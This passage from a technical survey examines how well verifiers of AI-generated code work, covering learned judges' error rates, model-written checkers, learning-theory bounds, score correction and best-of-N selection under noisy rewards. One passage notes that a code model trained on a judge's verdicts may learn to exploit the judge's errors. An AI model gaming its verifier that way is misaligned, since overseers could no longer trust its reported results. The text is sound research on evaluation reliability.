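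Small tasks support Kleppmann on length. The median VERINA specification has 4 lines and the median program has 9. But the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program only 38, so a specification isn't always shorter than its program, even on small tasks. These tasks are self-contained exercises, so they provide little evidence about whole applications.

A short specification can still be hard to judge. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether formal rules for a robot would always win a game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, so they did well on valid ones and badly on those that allowed a loss. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better. Participants were almost as confident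 in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The experiment by Siu and colleagues used rules about movement over time, not program contracts, and didn't compare reading rules with reading code. It therefore casts doubt on the claim that specifications are easy to check, but not on the claim that they are easier to check than programs.

The benefit also depends on writing the specification independently of the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models by giving them a requirement and a faulty program, without mentioning the fault, and asking for a specification. A specification can pass verification because it copies the program's mistake or because it is too weak to expose the mistake. The paper's method, RULER, has the model work out the expected conditions from the requirement before it uses the code.

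Restricting what specifications can express can make them easier to check. *FlowCheck* (2026) does this for web apps, with a language that covers only what users can see and do and how information moves. Astrogator's queries are readable for a similar reason, but the details they omit account for most of the wrong programs it accepts.

Another way is to ask the user about particular cases. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which looks for inputs on which a model's candidate programs disagree. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, the user might have to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about generated code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The weak specifications that DafnyCert finds could prompt similar questions,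 since most users could say whether a ladder with one rung at height 463 needs no more rungs without reading Dafny.

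## Learned judges

Many programming tasks have neither a formal specification nor thorough tests. A learned judge, a trained model that acts as the verifier, can work without them because it can read a short problem description in ordinary language. It can also detect bugs that tests rarely reach. The prime test `almost` passes every correct suite that leaves out 1,000,003, but a judge can read the line that returns the wrong answer for that number. But nothing guarantees that a judge's verdict is right, so we have to measure how often judges make each kind of mistake.

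### Scores and thresholds

A judge that answers yes or no is already a verifier. Other judges return a score $s(x,y)$, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose a threshold $t$ above which a program counts as accepted:

$$Z^t_x = \{\, y \in \mathcal{Y} \mid s(x,y) \ge t \,\}$$

Raising $t$ can only remove programs from this set. That may prevent false acceptances, but it may also cause false rejections. Suppose a judge gives the five prime programs these scores:

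| `slow` | `fast` | `buggy` | `lookup` | `only3` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepts all three correct programs and also `buggy`, so it is complete but unsound. With a threshold of 0.8, it accepts only `slow` and `fast`, so it is sound but incomplete. No threshold gives both properties, because `buggy` has a higher score than `lookup`. To be sound and complete on every problem, the judge would have to score all correct programs above the same threshold and all incorrect ones below it.

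A score can also rank programs without a threshold. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model chose one of three patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and 78.2% of its choices resolved the issue. On average, 76.1% of the patches did, and perfect choices would have resolved 84.4% of the issues.

### Random verdicts

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same judge may accept a program on one run and reject it on the next. The accepted set is then random too. Let $a(x,y)$ be the probability that the judge accepts program $y$ for problem $x$. We can restate the two properties with small error probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

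$$\text{sound up to } \alpha:\quad \forall x \in \mathcal{X}\;\; \forall y \notin Y_x \quad a(x,y) \le \alpha$$

$$\text{complete up to } \beta:\quad \forall x \in \mathcal{X}\;\; \forall y \in Y_x \quad a(x,y) \ge 1 - \beta$$

These conditions apply to each program separately, which makes them much stronger than a low average error rate. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of the incorrect programs in an experiment. It might accept each of them on one run in five, or it might always accept the same fifth of them and always reject the rest. In the first case, taking the majority of five independent runs reduces the false acceptance rate to about 6%. In the second case, the rate stays at 20% however many times the judge is run.

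If a judge accepts an incorrect program more than half the time, taking a majority vote over its repeated judgments makes acceptance more likely, as with the test oracles discussed earlier.

### Why a judge guarantees neither property

Unlike the result of a test or a proof check, a learned judge's verdict depends only on the program's text and the patterns the model learned in training. The verdict is therefore not guaranteed to match the program's behavior, and two programs that behave identically can receive different verdicts.

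The impossibility theorem also applies to learned judges. A judge that always returns a verdict in finite time is an algorithm, however it was trained, so it can't be both sound and complete for programs in an unrestricted language. Sampling the verdicts doesn't avoid this. Suppose a judge accepted every correct program with a probability above ½ and every incorrect one with a probability below ½. A model with a limited output length has finitely many possible answers, so in principle we could calculate each probability exactly and compare it with ½. This procedure would be a sound and complete verifier, which the theorem rules out.

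In practice, judges make mistakes long before the theorem matters. They misjudge short programs that always finish and that a few tests would settle.

A judge can offer a guarantee if it has to supply evidence that something else can check. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) includes a model's explanation of a faulty digit-counting function. The function's loop continues until the number becomes 12. The explanation cites 12345 as an input for which the loop stops too early, and running the function on that input confirms this. Jin and Chen count the diagnosis as wrong because it attributes the error to missing logic, when the defect is a wrong value. The failing input proves that the program is incorrect even if the diagnosis is mistaken.

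A verifier is complete if it rejects a program only when running it on the judge's failing input confirms the failure, provided that the input is permitted and we can tell that the output is wrong. If the judge also supplies the expected output, its mistakes can cause false rejections, as the wrong answer in the mistaken suite did. A verifier is as sound as its proof checker if it accepts a program only when the checker confirms the judge's proof. With both rules, a mistaken judge leaves more programs undecided but causes no false verdicts.

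### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen measured how often judges make each kind of mistake when they have a description but no tests. They used more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP (short Python exercises) and QuixBugs (algorithms with known bugs). Five models judged a correct program and a faulty one for each task, with three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

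The table shows the results on HumanEval. Each cell gives the false rejection rate, followed by the false acceptance rate.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
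| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

All five judges rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and more when the prompt also asked for a fix. The longer prompt mostly worked like a higher threshold for acceptance. On MBPP, it raised GPT-4o's false rejections from 184 to 451 (35.9% to 87.9%), while false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none. That is about 14 additional false rejections for each false acceptance avoided. With this prompt, GPT-4o came close to rejecting every program, which would make it useless as a verifier.

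But a prompt can also increase both of a judge's error rates. On QuixBugs, the longest prompt raised Llama's false rejection rate from 52.5% to 77.5% and its false acceptance rate from 27.5% to 30%.

These results don't show that reasoning harms a judge, because in both longer prompts the model is asked to give its verdict before explaining it. Jin and Chen mention earlier work in which models did better when they analyzed the code before giving a verdict.

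The explanations suggest why judges reject correct programs. In 48.2% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting a correct program, the judge claimed a logic error, often without a checkable example. In another 14.1% it added a requirement that the task didn't contain, in 13.2% it claimed a boundary error, such as < in place of ≤, and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. GPT-4o, which also did the labeling, identified 61 contradictions between verdict and explanation in its own answers. In 93% of them, it had rejected a program that it described as correct in its explanation.

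The exact rates are uncertain, and the models are now old. In a later comparison with the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 46% of the correct HumanEval programs instead of 36%. Jin and Chen also acknowledge that a reference solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings of a vague description, so some "false" rejections may be defensible.

Jin and Chen then used the judge's proposed fixes to check its rejections. When a judge rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix either failed or behaved identically, they changed the verdict to accept. If the original failed and the fix passed, they kept the rejection. Averaged over the five judges, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False acceptances rose slightly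 in most cases, because some faulty programs also pass the tests.

Much of this improvement comes from the benchmark's tests, which the reference solutions should pass. Someone who already has those tests could simply run them. The experiment therefore supports running the code when possible but doesn't show how to improve a judge when there are no tests.

### Judges that accept invented names

Newer judges reject far fewer correct programs, at least on a narrower task. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice when code refers to something that doesn't exist. Each of its 1,951 examples is a source file in two versions, one with a missing piece filled in correctly and one with an invented method, parameter, variable or import in that piece. The researchers ran both versions of every file to confirm that the correct one works and the other fails with the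 expected error. Eight models judged each version separately and reasoned before they answered. The table shows four of them. The last two columns count a pair only if the judge was right about both versions.

| Judge | Correct versions accepted | Wrong versions rejected | Both right | Both right, imports only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 96.9% | 91.2% | 88.2% | 75.4% |
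| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 86.5% | 82.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 71.6% | 52.3% | 48.7% |

All eight judges made more false acceptances than false rejections, the opposite of what Jin and Chen found. Imports were harder to judge than undefined variables, which Claude Opus 4.5 judged correctly 98.1% of the time. A judge can find an undefined variable by reading the file, but the file doesn't show whether a library contains a particular module. The judge has to rely on its training for that, whereas running the program shows it immediately.

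An earlier round of the same project shows how much the labels matter. GPT-5.2-Codex was then right about both versions in 56% to 90% of pairs, depending on the type of error. But the labels came from the model that invented the errors, and nobody had yet run the code. Erfanian and colleagues warn that some of those labels may have been wrong, a problem the figures in the table don't have.

These results depend on how the researchers chose the examples. Four models judged the candidates, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least one model accepted the wrong version or at least two rejected the correct one. The benchmark is therefore harder than ordinary code, and probably hardest for GPT-5.2-Codex, because the examples were selected partly based on its mistakes. Also, a version counts as "correct" if it runs without an error, which doesn't show that the program does what its author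 wanted.

### Judging patches to real projects

Patches to large projects are harder to judge because their effect depends on code elsewhere in the project. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge 8,743 patches that 35 versions of a coding agent wrote for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. A patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. The judges' median false acceptance rates, the share of failing patches they accepted, were between 40% and 66%. Their median false rejection rates were between 10% and 22%.

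The error rates also depended on which agent wrote the patch. On the same task, judges accepted more of the failed patches when a stronger agent had written them. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of a second agent, OpenHands. One explanation is that a stronger agent's mistakes are subtler. A false acceptance rate measured on one agent's patches may therefore underestimate the rate for a stronger successor.

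Flawed tests could produce the same pattern. Many of the SWE-bench Verified tests that OpenAI audited rejected valid fixes. Li's method counts a judge's acceptance of such a fix as a false acceptance. A stronger agent presumably writes more valid fixes that these tests reject, so the judges' apparent error rate would rise with the agent's ability even if the judges were right. Li describes the test results as a reference standard, not the truth, and human review of the patches is still pending.

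The reverse, using a judge's labels to evaluate tests, has a similar weakness. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a system that turns developers' sessions with coding agents into benchmark tasks with model-written tests. GPT-6 Astra judged whether each patch was correct. By its verdicts, the first versions of the tests rejected 68.0% of the correct patches from one model and 80.9% of those from another, mostly because they required details of the original fix. Revising the tests reduced these rates by 34 and 32 percentage points but raised the false acceptance rates by 16.2 and 17.5 points.

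That tradeoff is worthwhile if GPT-6 Astra's verdicts are accurate. But if the model tends to accept faulty patches, as Li's judges apparently did, some of the "false" rejections were correct, and loosening the tests did more harm than the figures show.

### Models that write checkers

A model can also write a program that judges candidate programs. This checker can run the candidates, its verdicts are repeatable if its environment is stable, and people can read its rules. But if the model misunderstood the task, the checker repeats that mistake on every candidate.

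Checkers are useful when a task has several correct outputs. If the task is to return any prime greater than n, for example, a short program can check that the output is prime and greater than n. Organizers of programming contests call such a program a special judge. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 34,757 Python problems and estimated that 14.6% need a special judge. On those problems, comparing outputs exactly would reject 59% of the reference solutions.

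In one study, four models wrote special judges for 27 contest problems, and the judges were tested on 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions. They accepted 90.0% to 96.3% of the correct submissions and rejected 84.2% to 88.5% of the incorrect ones, depending on the model. Before using a special judge, the study's system checks that it accepts a known correct solution and rejects an empty or known incorrect output. Even with a perfect special judge, a test suite can miss errors on inputs it leaves out.

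Writing a checker without a known solution is much harder. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write a checker for each of 222 tasks, given the task's instructions and environment. The tasks covered calls to software tools, changes to the state of a system, and 47 code changes from SWE-bench Verified. They then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases, including 1,566 correct solutions. The correct ones included the reference solutions, versions with superficial changes, and solutions that took a different approach.

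GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score in the common setup. Its checkers accepted 1,012 of the 1,566 correct solutions (64.6%) and 228 of the 3,427 incorrect ones (6.7%). On the code tasks alone, averaged by task, they accepted 78.3% of the correct solutions and rejected 97.5% of the incorrect ones. The average model's checkers accepted 40.2% of the correct solutions to the code tasks.

The checkers rejected ordinary solutions as well as unusual ones. GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted 154 of the 222 reference solutions (69%), 68% of the versions with superficial changes, and 57% of the solutions that took a different approach. In a separate run with the same model, 123 of the 222 checkers accepted every correct solution to their task, 76 accepted none, and 23 accepted some but not all. Of those 76, 75 also rejected every incorrect solution, and they caused 94% of the false rejections.

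More than half of the checkers were complete for the hidden cases, while about a third behaved like the verifier that rejects everything, so the overall acceptance rate of about two thirds doesn't describe a typical checker. ScaleBox checks that a special judge accepts a known correct solution, which would have caught the second group. The models in VerifierBench had no such solution and would have had to produce one themselves.

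The models wrote test solutions, but these often contained the same mistaken assumption as the checker. One checker for a Django issue rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such changes and all four correct patches in the hidden cases made them. The model had tested the checker with a patch to a different file, which the checker accepted. More tests of that kind would not have exposed the mistake. In other cases, the model submitted a checker that had not accepted a complete solution in any test.

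The labels in VerifierBench come from the original benchmarks' checkers, which also contained errors. Yin and colleagues removed 45 of their original 267 tasks because of these errors. In 35 of the 45, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

### Learning a verifier from examples

None of these experiments shows how much data a model would need before we could rely on its verdicts. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies this question mathematically for reasoning traces, the series of steps a model writes to solve a problem. A verifier reads the steps in order and accepts the trace if it finds no faulty step.

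The standard of correctness is a reference reasoner $g$, which gives the set $g(x)$ of correct traces for each problem. If $Z_x$ is the set of complete traces that the verifier accepts, it is sound for problem $x$ if

$$Z_x \subseteq g(x)$$

It is $\gamma$-complete if it accepts a trace drawn at random from $g(x)$ with probability at least $\gamma$:

$$\Pr_{\tau \sim D_x}\big[\tau \in Z_x\big] \ge \gamma$$

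where $D_x$ is a probability distribution over the correct traces. Soundness still allows no exceptions on a given problem, whereas completeness has become a rate. The problems also come from a distribution, and the aim is a verifier with both properties on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of them. Lu and colleagues report a similar measure for test suites when they count the tasks on which a suite rejects every incorrect patch, and separately those on which it accepts every correct one.

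Suppose the learner must choose from a finite class $H$ of possible verifiers, one of which is always right. In the simplest setting, the training data are correct and faulty traces, with the first faulty step marked, and the verifier only has to do well on traces from the same distribution. To keep the error rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

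examples and choose any verifier in $H$ that fits them all. For a million possible verifiers and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that is about 340 examples.

This guarantee no longer holds if the generator revises its output in response to the verdicts. For example, if the verifier rejects the third step and the generator changes it, the new trace no longer comes from the original distribution. Soundness for a problem avoids this difficulty because it covers every possible trace, including revised ones.

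If each problem has only a few correct traces and the training data contain all of them, soundness requires no more examples than the simple guarantee. If there are many correct traces and the data contain just one random correct trace per problem, Balcan and colleagues' method is to accept a trace only if every verifier that fits the data accepts it. This never accepts a faulty trace, because the verifiers that fit the data include one that is always right. But in the worst case the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $|H|$. With a million possible verifiers, $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, their bound is about 277 million examples.

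To see why, suppose there are a million kinds of trace, exactly one kind is faulty, and the learner sees only correct examples. Each example clears at most one kind. A sound verifier must reject every kind that might still be the faulty one, so it rejects most correct traces until it has seen most of the kinds. (Balcan and colleagues show that some classes with more structure need far fewer examples.)

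*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the traces come from a fixed distribution. The verifier receives problems and traces in any order, predicts the first faulty step of each trace, and then learns the right answer. It makes a soundness mistake if it places the first fault too late or misses it, and a completeness mistake if it places the fault too early or finds one where there is none.

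If both kinds of mistake are allowed, a verifier that follows the majority of the remaining candidates in $H$ makes at most about $\log_2 |H|$ mistakes, or 20 for a million candidates. If it may never make a soundness mistake, it can be forced to make $|H| - 1$ completeness mistakes. Between these extremes, the verifier has a budget of $k$ soundness mistakes. The paper defines a quantity called the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, which equals the smallest total number of mistakes that a deterministic verifier can guarantee within the budget. For a finite class, the total is at most the largest $m$ for which

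$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1} \binom{m}{i} \le |H|$$

For a million candidates, this gives 999,999 mistakes with a budget of zero, 1,413 with a budget of one and 181 with a budget of two. A budget of one helps even more in the example with one faulty kind among a million. The verifier can accept every trace until it accepts a faulty one, and that single mistake identifies the faulty kind.

Both papers concern reasoning traces, and not everything in them applies to code. A reader can often check a step of an argument from the steps before it, but whether a line of a program is right may depend on later lines. We can still treat a whole program as a trace with one step. The definitions then carry over, with $g(x)$ as a set of reference programs, and so does the difference in difficulty between achieving a low average error and achieving soundness against every program. The easier route to soundness doesn't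 carry over, because it requires all the correct answers to each training problem, and a programming task has infinitely many correct programs. A verifier that accepted only a few reference programs would amount to exact matching again.

The warning about changing distributions also applies to learned judges. A judge trained on one model's programs is not guaranteed to be accurate on another model's programs, or on programs the same model writes after seeing the judge's verdicts. By then, the model may also have learned to exploit the judge's errors.

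The hardest assumption to satisfy for code is that $H$ contains a verifier that is always right. The impossibility theorem rules this out for an unrestricted language. If program length is limited, such a verifier exists, but nobody knows whether any class of models we can train contains it.

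## Error rates in scoring, selection and training

Most verifiers of generated code are neither sound nor complete, so anyone who relies on their verdicts needs to know how often they make each kind of mistake. Suppose a model receives problems from some collection and writes a program for each. This gives a probability distribution over pairs of a problem $x$ and a program $y$, and the verifier has two rates on that distribution:

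$$t = \Pr\big(v(x,y) = 1 \mid y \in Y_x\big) \qquad f = \Pr\big(v(x,y) = 1 \mid y \notin Y_x\big)$$

The verifier accepts a share $t$ of correct programs and a share $f$ of incorrect ones. A verifier that accepts everything has $t = f = 1$, and one that rejects everything has $t = f = 0$.

A sound verifier has $f = 0$ on every distribution, and a complete one has $t = 1$. But having $f = 0$ or $t = 1$ on one distribution doesn't make a verifier sound or complete. If a model's only incorrect prime test is `return n == 3`, the short suite that tests 3, 4 and 5 has $f = 0$, but it is still unsound because it would accept `buggy`. Rejecting every incorrect program in a finite sample doesn't even show that $f = 0$ on the distribution sampled, since a verifier with $f = 0.01$ has about a 5% chance of rejecting all the incorrect programs in a sample of 300.

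### The rates depend on the generator

The same verifier can have very different error rates on programs from two models. Suppose 10% of one model's incorrect prime tests are `buggy` and 90% are `only3`, while 90% of another model's are `buggy` and 10% are `only3`. The short suite accepts `buggy` and rejects `only3`, so $f$ is 0.1 for the first model and 0.9 for the second.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured this effect on HumanEval, using the benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Across 17 models, $f$ rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with the models' accuracy was 0.97. Li found a similar pattern for learned judges, and a likely reason is again that stronger models make subtler mistakes.

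As in Li's experiment, flawed reference tests could explain part of the rise. If the larger test set wrongly rejects 2% of correct programs, those programs make up about 15% of the programs labeled incorrect when a model is right 90% of the time, but only 0.2% when it is right 10% of the time. The original tests probably accept these wrongly rejected programs.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are incorrect, which also depends on how many programs were incorrect to begin with. Their finding that weaker models have higher rates therefore need not conflict with $f$ being higher for stronger models. Suppose 10% of a weak model's programs are correct and $f$ is 1.5%, while 90% of a strong model's programs are correct and $f$ is 31%. If no correct programs are rejected, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are incorrect, compared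 with about 3% of the strong model's.

A verifier that returns scores can be adjusted for a new generator by resetting its acceptance threshold, but a pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to reset. Iyengar tested 19 reward models (learned models that score answers) on math answers from two generators of different strength. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the stronger generator's incorrect answers than of the weaker one's. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would produce.

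### Correcting a score

A benchmark reports the share of programs that the verifier accepts. If $p$ is the true share of correct programs, then a fraction $pt$ of all programs are correct and accepted, and a fraction $(1-p)f$ are incorrect and accepted. The observed pass rate is therefore

$$a = pt + (1-p)f$$

The table shows what happens for a verifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$.

| True share correct ($p$) | Observed pass rate ($a$) | Accepted programs that are correct | Rejected programs that are correct |
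|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 82% | 98.8% | 50% |

The verifier's error rates are the same in every row. But when only one program in ten is correct, incorrect programs are so numerous that the verifier accepts as many of them as correct ones, so half of the accepted programs are incorrect. The observed score is too high for the weak model and too low for the strong one. At $p = 0.5$, false acceptances and false rejections are equal in number, so the score is right even though the verifier misjudges one program in ten.

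If we know $t$ and $f$, and they differ, we can solve the equation for $p$:

$$p = \frac{a - f}{t - f}$$

An observed pass rate of 18% then gives (0.18 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 10%, the true rate. This formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, is a standard way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to learned judges. Both estimate $t$ and $f$ from a calibration set of answers whose correctness is already known.

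The estimates need to be accurate. If the calibration set contains 100 incorrect programs and the verifier accepts 10 of them, the true $f$ could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. With an observed pass rate of 18% and $t = 0.9$, the corrected score is 16% if $f$ is 4% and 3% if $f$ is 16%.

The correction also magnifies errors in the observed pass rate when $t$ and $f$ are close. With $t = 0.55$ and $f = 0.45$, an error of one percentage point changes the corrected score by ten percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases, and notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

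Iyengar's results suggest that this assumption can fail badly. Suppose someone measures $f = 0.015$ on a weak model's programs and uses it to correct the score of a strong model that is right 80% of the time and whose actual $f$ is 0.31. With no false rejections, the observed pass rate is 86.2%, and the correction reduces it only to 86.0%.

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for two models and $t$ is greater than $f$, their scores still rank them correctly, but the gap between them is multiplied by $t - f$. If the rates differ, the ranking can be wrong. With no false rejections, a model that is right 60% of the time with $f = 0.3$ passes 72% of the time, while a better model that is right 65% of the time with $f = 0.05$ passes about 67% of the time.

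### Taking the first accepted program

Suppose a model writes programs until the verifier accepts one, and its attempts on a problem are independent, with fixed $p$, $t$ and $f$. Each accepted program is correct with probability $pt/a$, however many attempts came before it. Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with a correct program within $N$ attempts is

$$\frac{pt}{a}\,\big(1 - (1-a)^N\big)$$

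The part in parentheses is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. For a problem with $p = 0.1$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the results are:

| Attempts | At least one attempt is correct | The user receives a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

With more attempts, the model almost certainly writes a correct program, but half the time the verifier accepts an incorrect one first. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that, for the same reason, no number of attempts lets a weak model match a strong one if the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than the share of the weak model's accepted programs that are correct.

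The limit depends on the ratio of $f$ to $t$:

$$\frac{pt}{a} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,f/t}$$

With $f = 0$, the limit is 100% for any $t$ above zero, so false rejections only increase the number of attempts needed. But if the verifier also accepts some incorrect programs, false rejections lower the limit. In the example above, halving $t$ to 0.45 lowers the limit from 50% to 33%, because incorrect programs have more chances to be accepted first.

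The same ratio determines whether asking several judges helps. In an experiment with eight learned judges, Iyengar compared one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random. On a set of math problems, using the majority raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5% and the share of incorrect answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio got slightly worse. On a set of hard science questions, the majority accepted more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones, and the success rate with 64 attempts per question rose by 4.8 percentage points.

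Across a benchmark, the share of accepted programs that are incorrect rises with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues explain that the model solves easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be incorrect. Suppose half of the problems have $p = 0.9$ and half have $p = 0.1$, again with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$. After one attempt per problem, 10% of accepted programs are incorrect. With unlimited attempts, every problem gets an accepted program, and about 26% of them are incorrect.

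How strict a verifier should be also depends on how many attempts the agent makes. In Iyengar's experiment with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a learned verifier estimated the probability that each patch was correct. When the agent made only one attempt, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct and there were no other attempts to replace them. Iyengar's planning method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

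### Taking the highest score

A system can instead generate $N$ programs and return the one with the highest score. If even a few programs are badly overrated, the system may return one of them instead of a better program.

Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and score 0.9, 49% are incorrect and score 0.3, and the remaining 1% are incorrect but score 0.99. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 programs gives a correct one 90% of the time. This falls to 37% with 100 programs and to less than 1% with 500, because a sample of 500 almost always includes an incorrect program that scores 0.99. Taking the first program that scores above 0.8 would give a correct one about 98% of the time with any large number of attempts.

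In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) studied this effect with very simple programs, each a sequence of operations chosen from adding 1, subtracting 1, doubling, tripling, negating and squaring. For each of 60 tasks, they drew a hidden target program with four operations. A candidate's true score was the share of eight inputs on which its output matched the target's.

Their learned verifier predicted this score without running the program. It used only the program's length and how often each operation and each pair of neighboring operations occurred. They fitted it on 1,000 random programs per task with known scores. They then compared the program it ranked highest among $N$ candidates with the one that had the highest true score. Writing $G$ for the true score, $y^V_N$ for the verifier's choice and $y^G_N$ for the best candidate, their measure is

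$$\text{Snd@}N = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[G(y^V_N)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[G(y^G_N)\big]}$$

| Candidates ($N$) | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snd@$N$ | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

With only one candidate, every verifier makes the same choice, so the 1.00 at $N = 1$ isn't evidence that the verifier was good. The programs it chose improved up to about 512 candidates, though much more slowly than the best available ones, and then got worse. At 2,048 candidates, its choices had an average true score of 0.10, compared with 0.83 for the best candidates.

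Reddy and Karmakar call this measure "Soundness-under-Pressure", but it isn't soundness in Wilf and colleagues' sense, because it is a ratio of average scores with partial credit rather than a statement about which programs the verifier accepts. A verifier that rejects every program is sound, but if it gives them all the same score, the choice is random and Snd@$N$ falls as $N$ grows. The "true" score also comes from only eight inputs, and two different programs can agree on all of them.

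The decline was not universal either. Reddy and Karmakar wrote down their predictions, then repeated the experiment with ten operations, 16 inputs and about ten billion possible programs. With a similarly simple verifier, Snd@$N$ fell to 0.32 at 4,096 candidates. They had predicted that the true score of this verifier's choices would collapse, but it leveled off. With a stronger verifier, Snd@$N$ ended at 0.59 and the choices were still improving.

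They also tested language models as judges, using Python programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for MBPP. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Snd@$N$ fell from 0.84 with two candidates to 0.73 with 32. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.86 to 0.82, a drop that could be due to chance. These figures exclude problems on which all the candidates had the same true score.

Reddy and Karmakar prove that if scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the expected gain from choosing the best-scored of $N$ candidates is $\rho$ times the gain with a perfect verifier. With $\rho = 0.5$, selection achieves half the gain of a perfect verifier at every $N$, but adding candidates never lowers the expected quality. Quality declines with more candidates only if errors are concentrated among the highest scores, like the 1% of overrated programs in the example above.

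### How mistakes affect a reward

In GRPO, a widely used method for training on a verifier's rewards, the model writes a group of programs for each problem. Training makes a program more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The method divides the difference between a program's reward and the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a group has two correct and two incorrect programs, and the verifier accepts one of each. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the normalized reward is +1 for the two accepted programs and −1 for the two rejected ones. Training therefore encourages the accepted incorrect program as strongly as the accepted correct one, and discourages both rejected programs equally. If all the programs in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

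Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed what happens on average when the mistakes are random. A correct program has an expected reward of $t$ and an incorrect one $f$. After GRPO's adjustments, the average advantage of correct programs over incorrect ones is

$$\frac{t - f}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

where $a$ is again the pass rate. If $t$ is greater than $f$, correct programs become more common. If the two are equal, training has no consistent direction, and if $t$ is less than $f$, incorrect programs take over. Within the model, random mistakes that leave $t$ above $f$ only slow learning and don't change where it ends.

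Rad and colleagues tested this by randomly changing the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $t - f$, as predicted. But the runs had a fixed length, so slower learning still meant a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi report 20.8% accuracy with clean rewards. With $t - f = 0.3$, accuracy reached 16.0% when most mistakes were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances.

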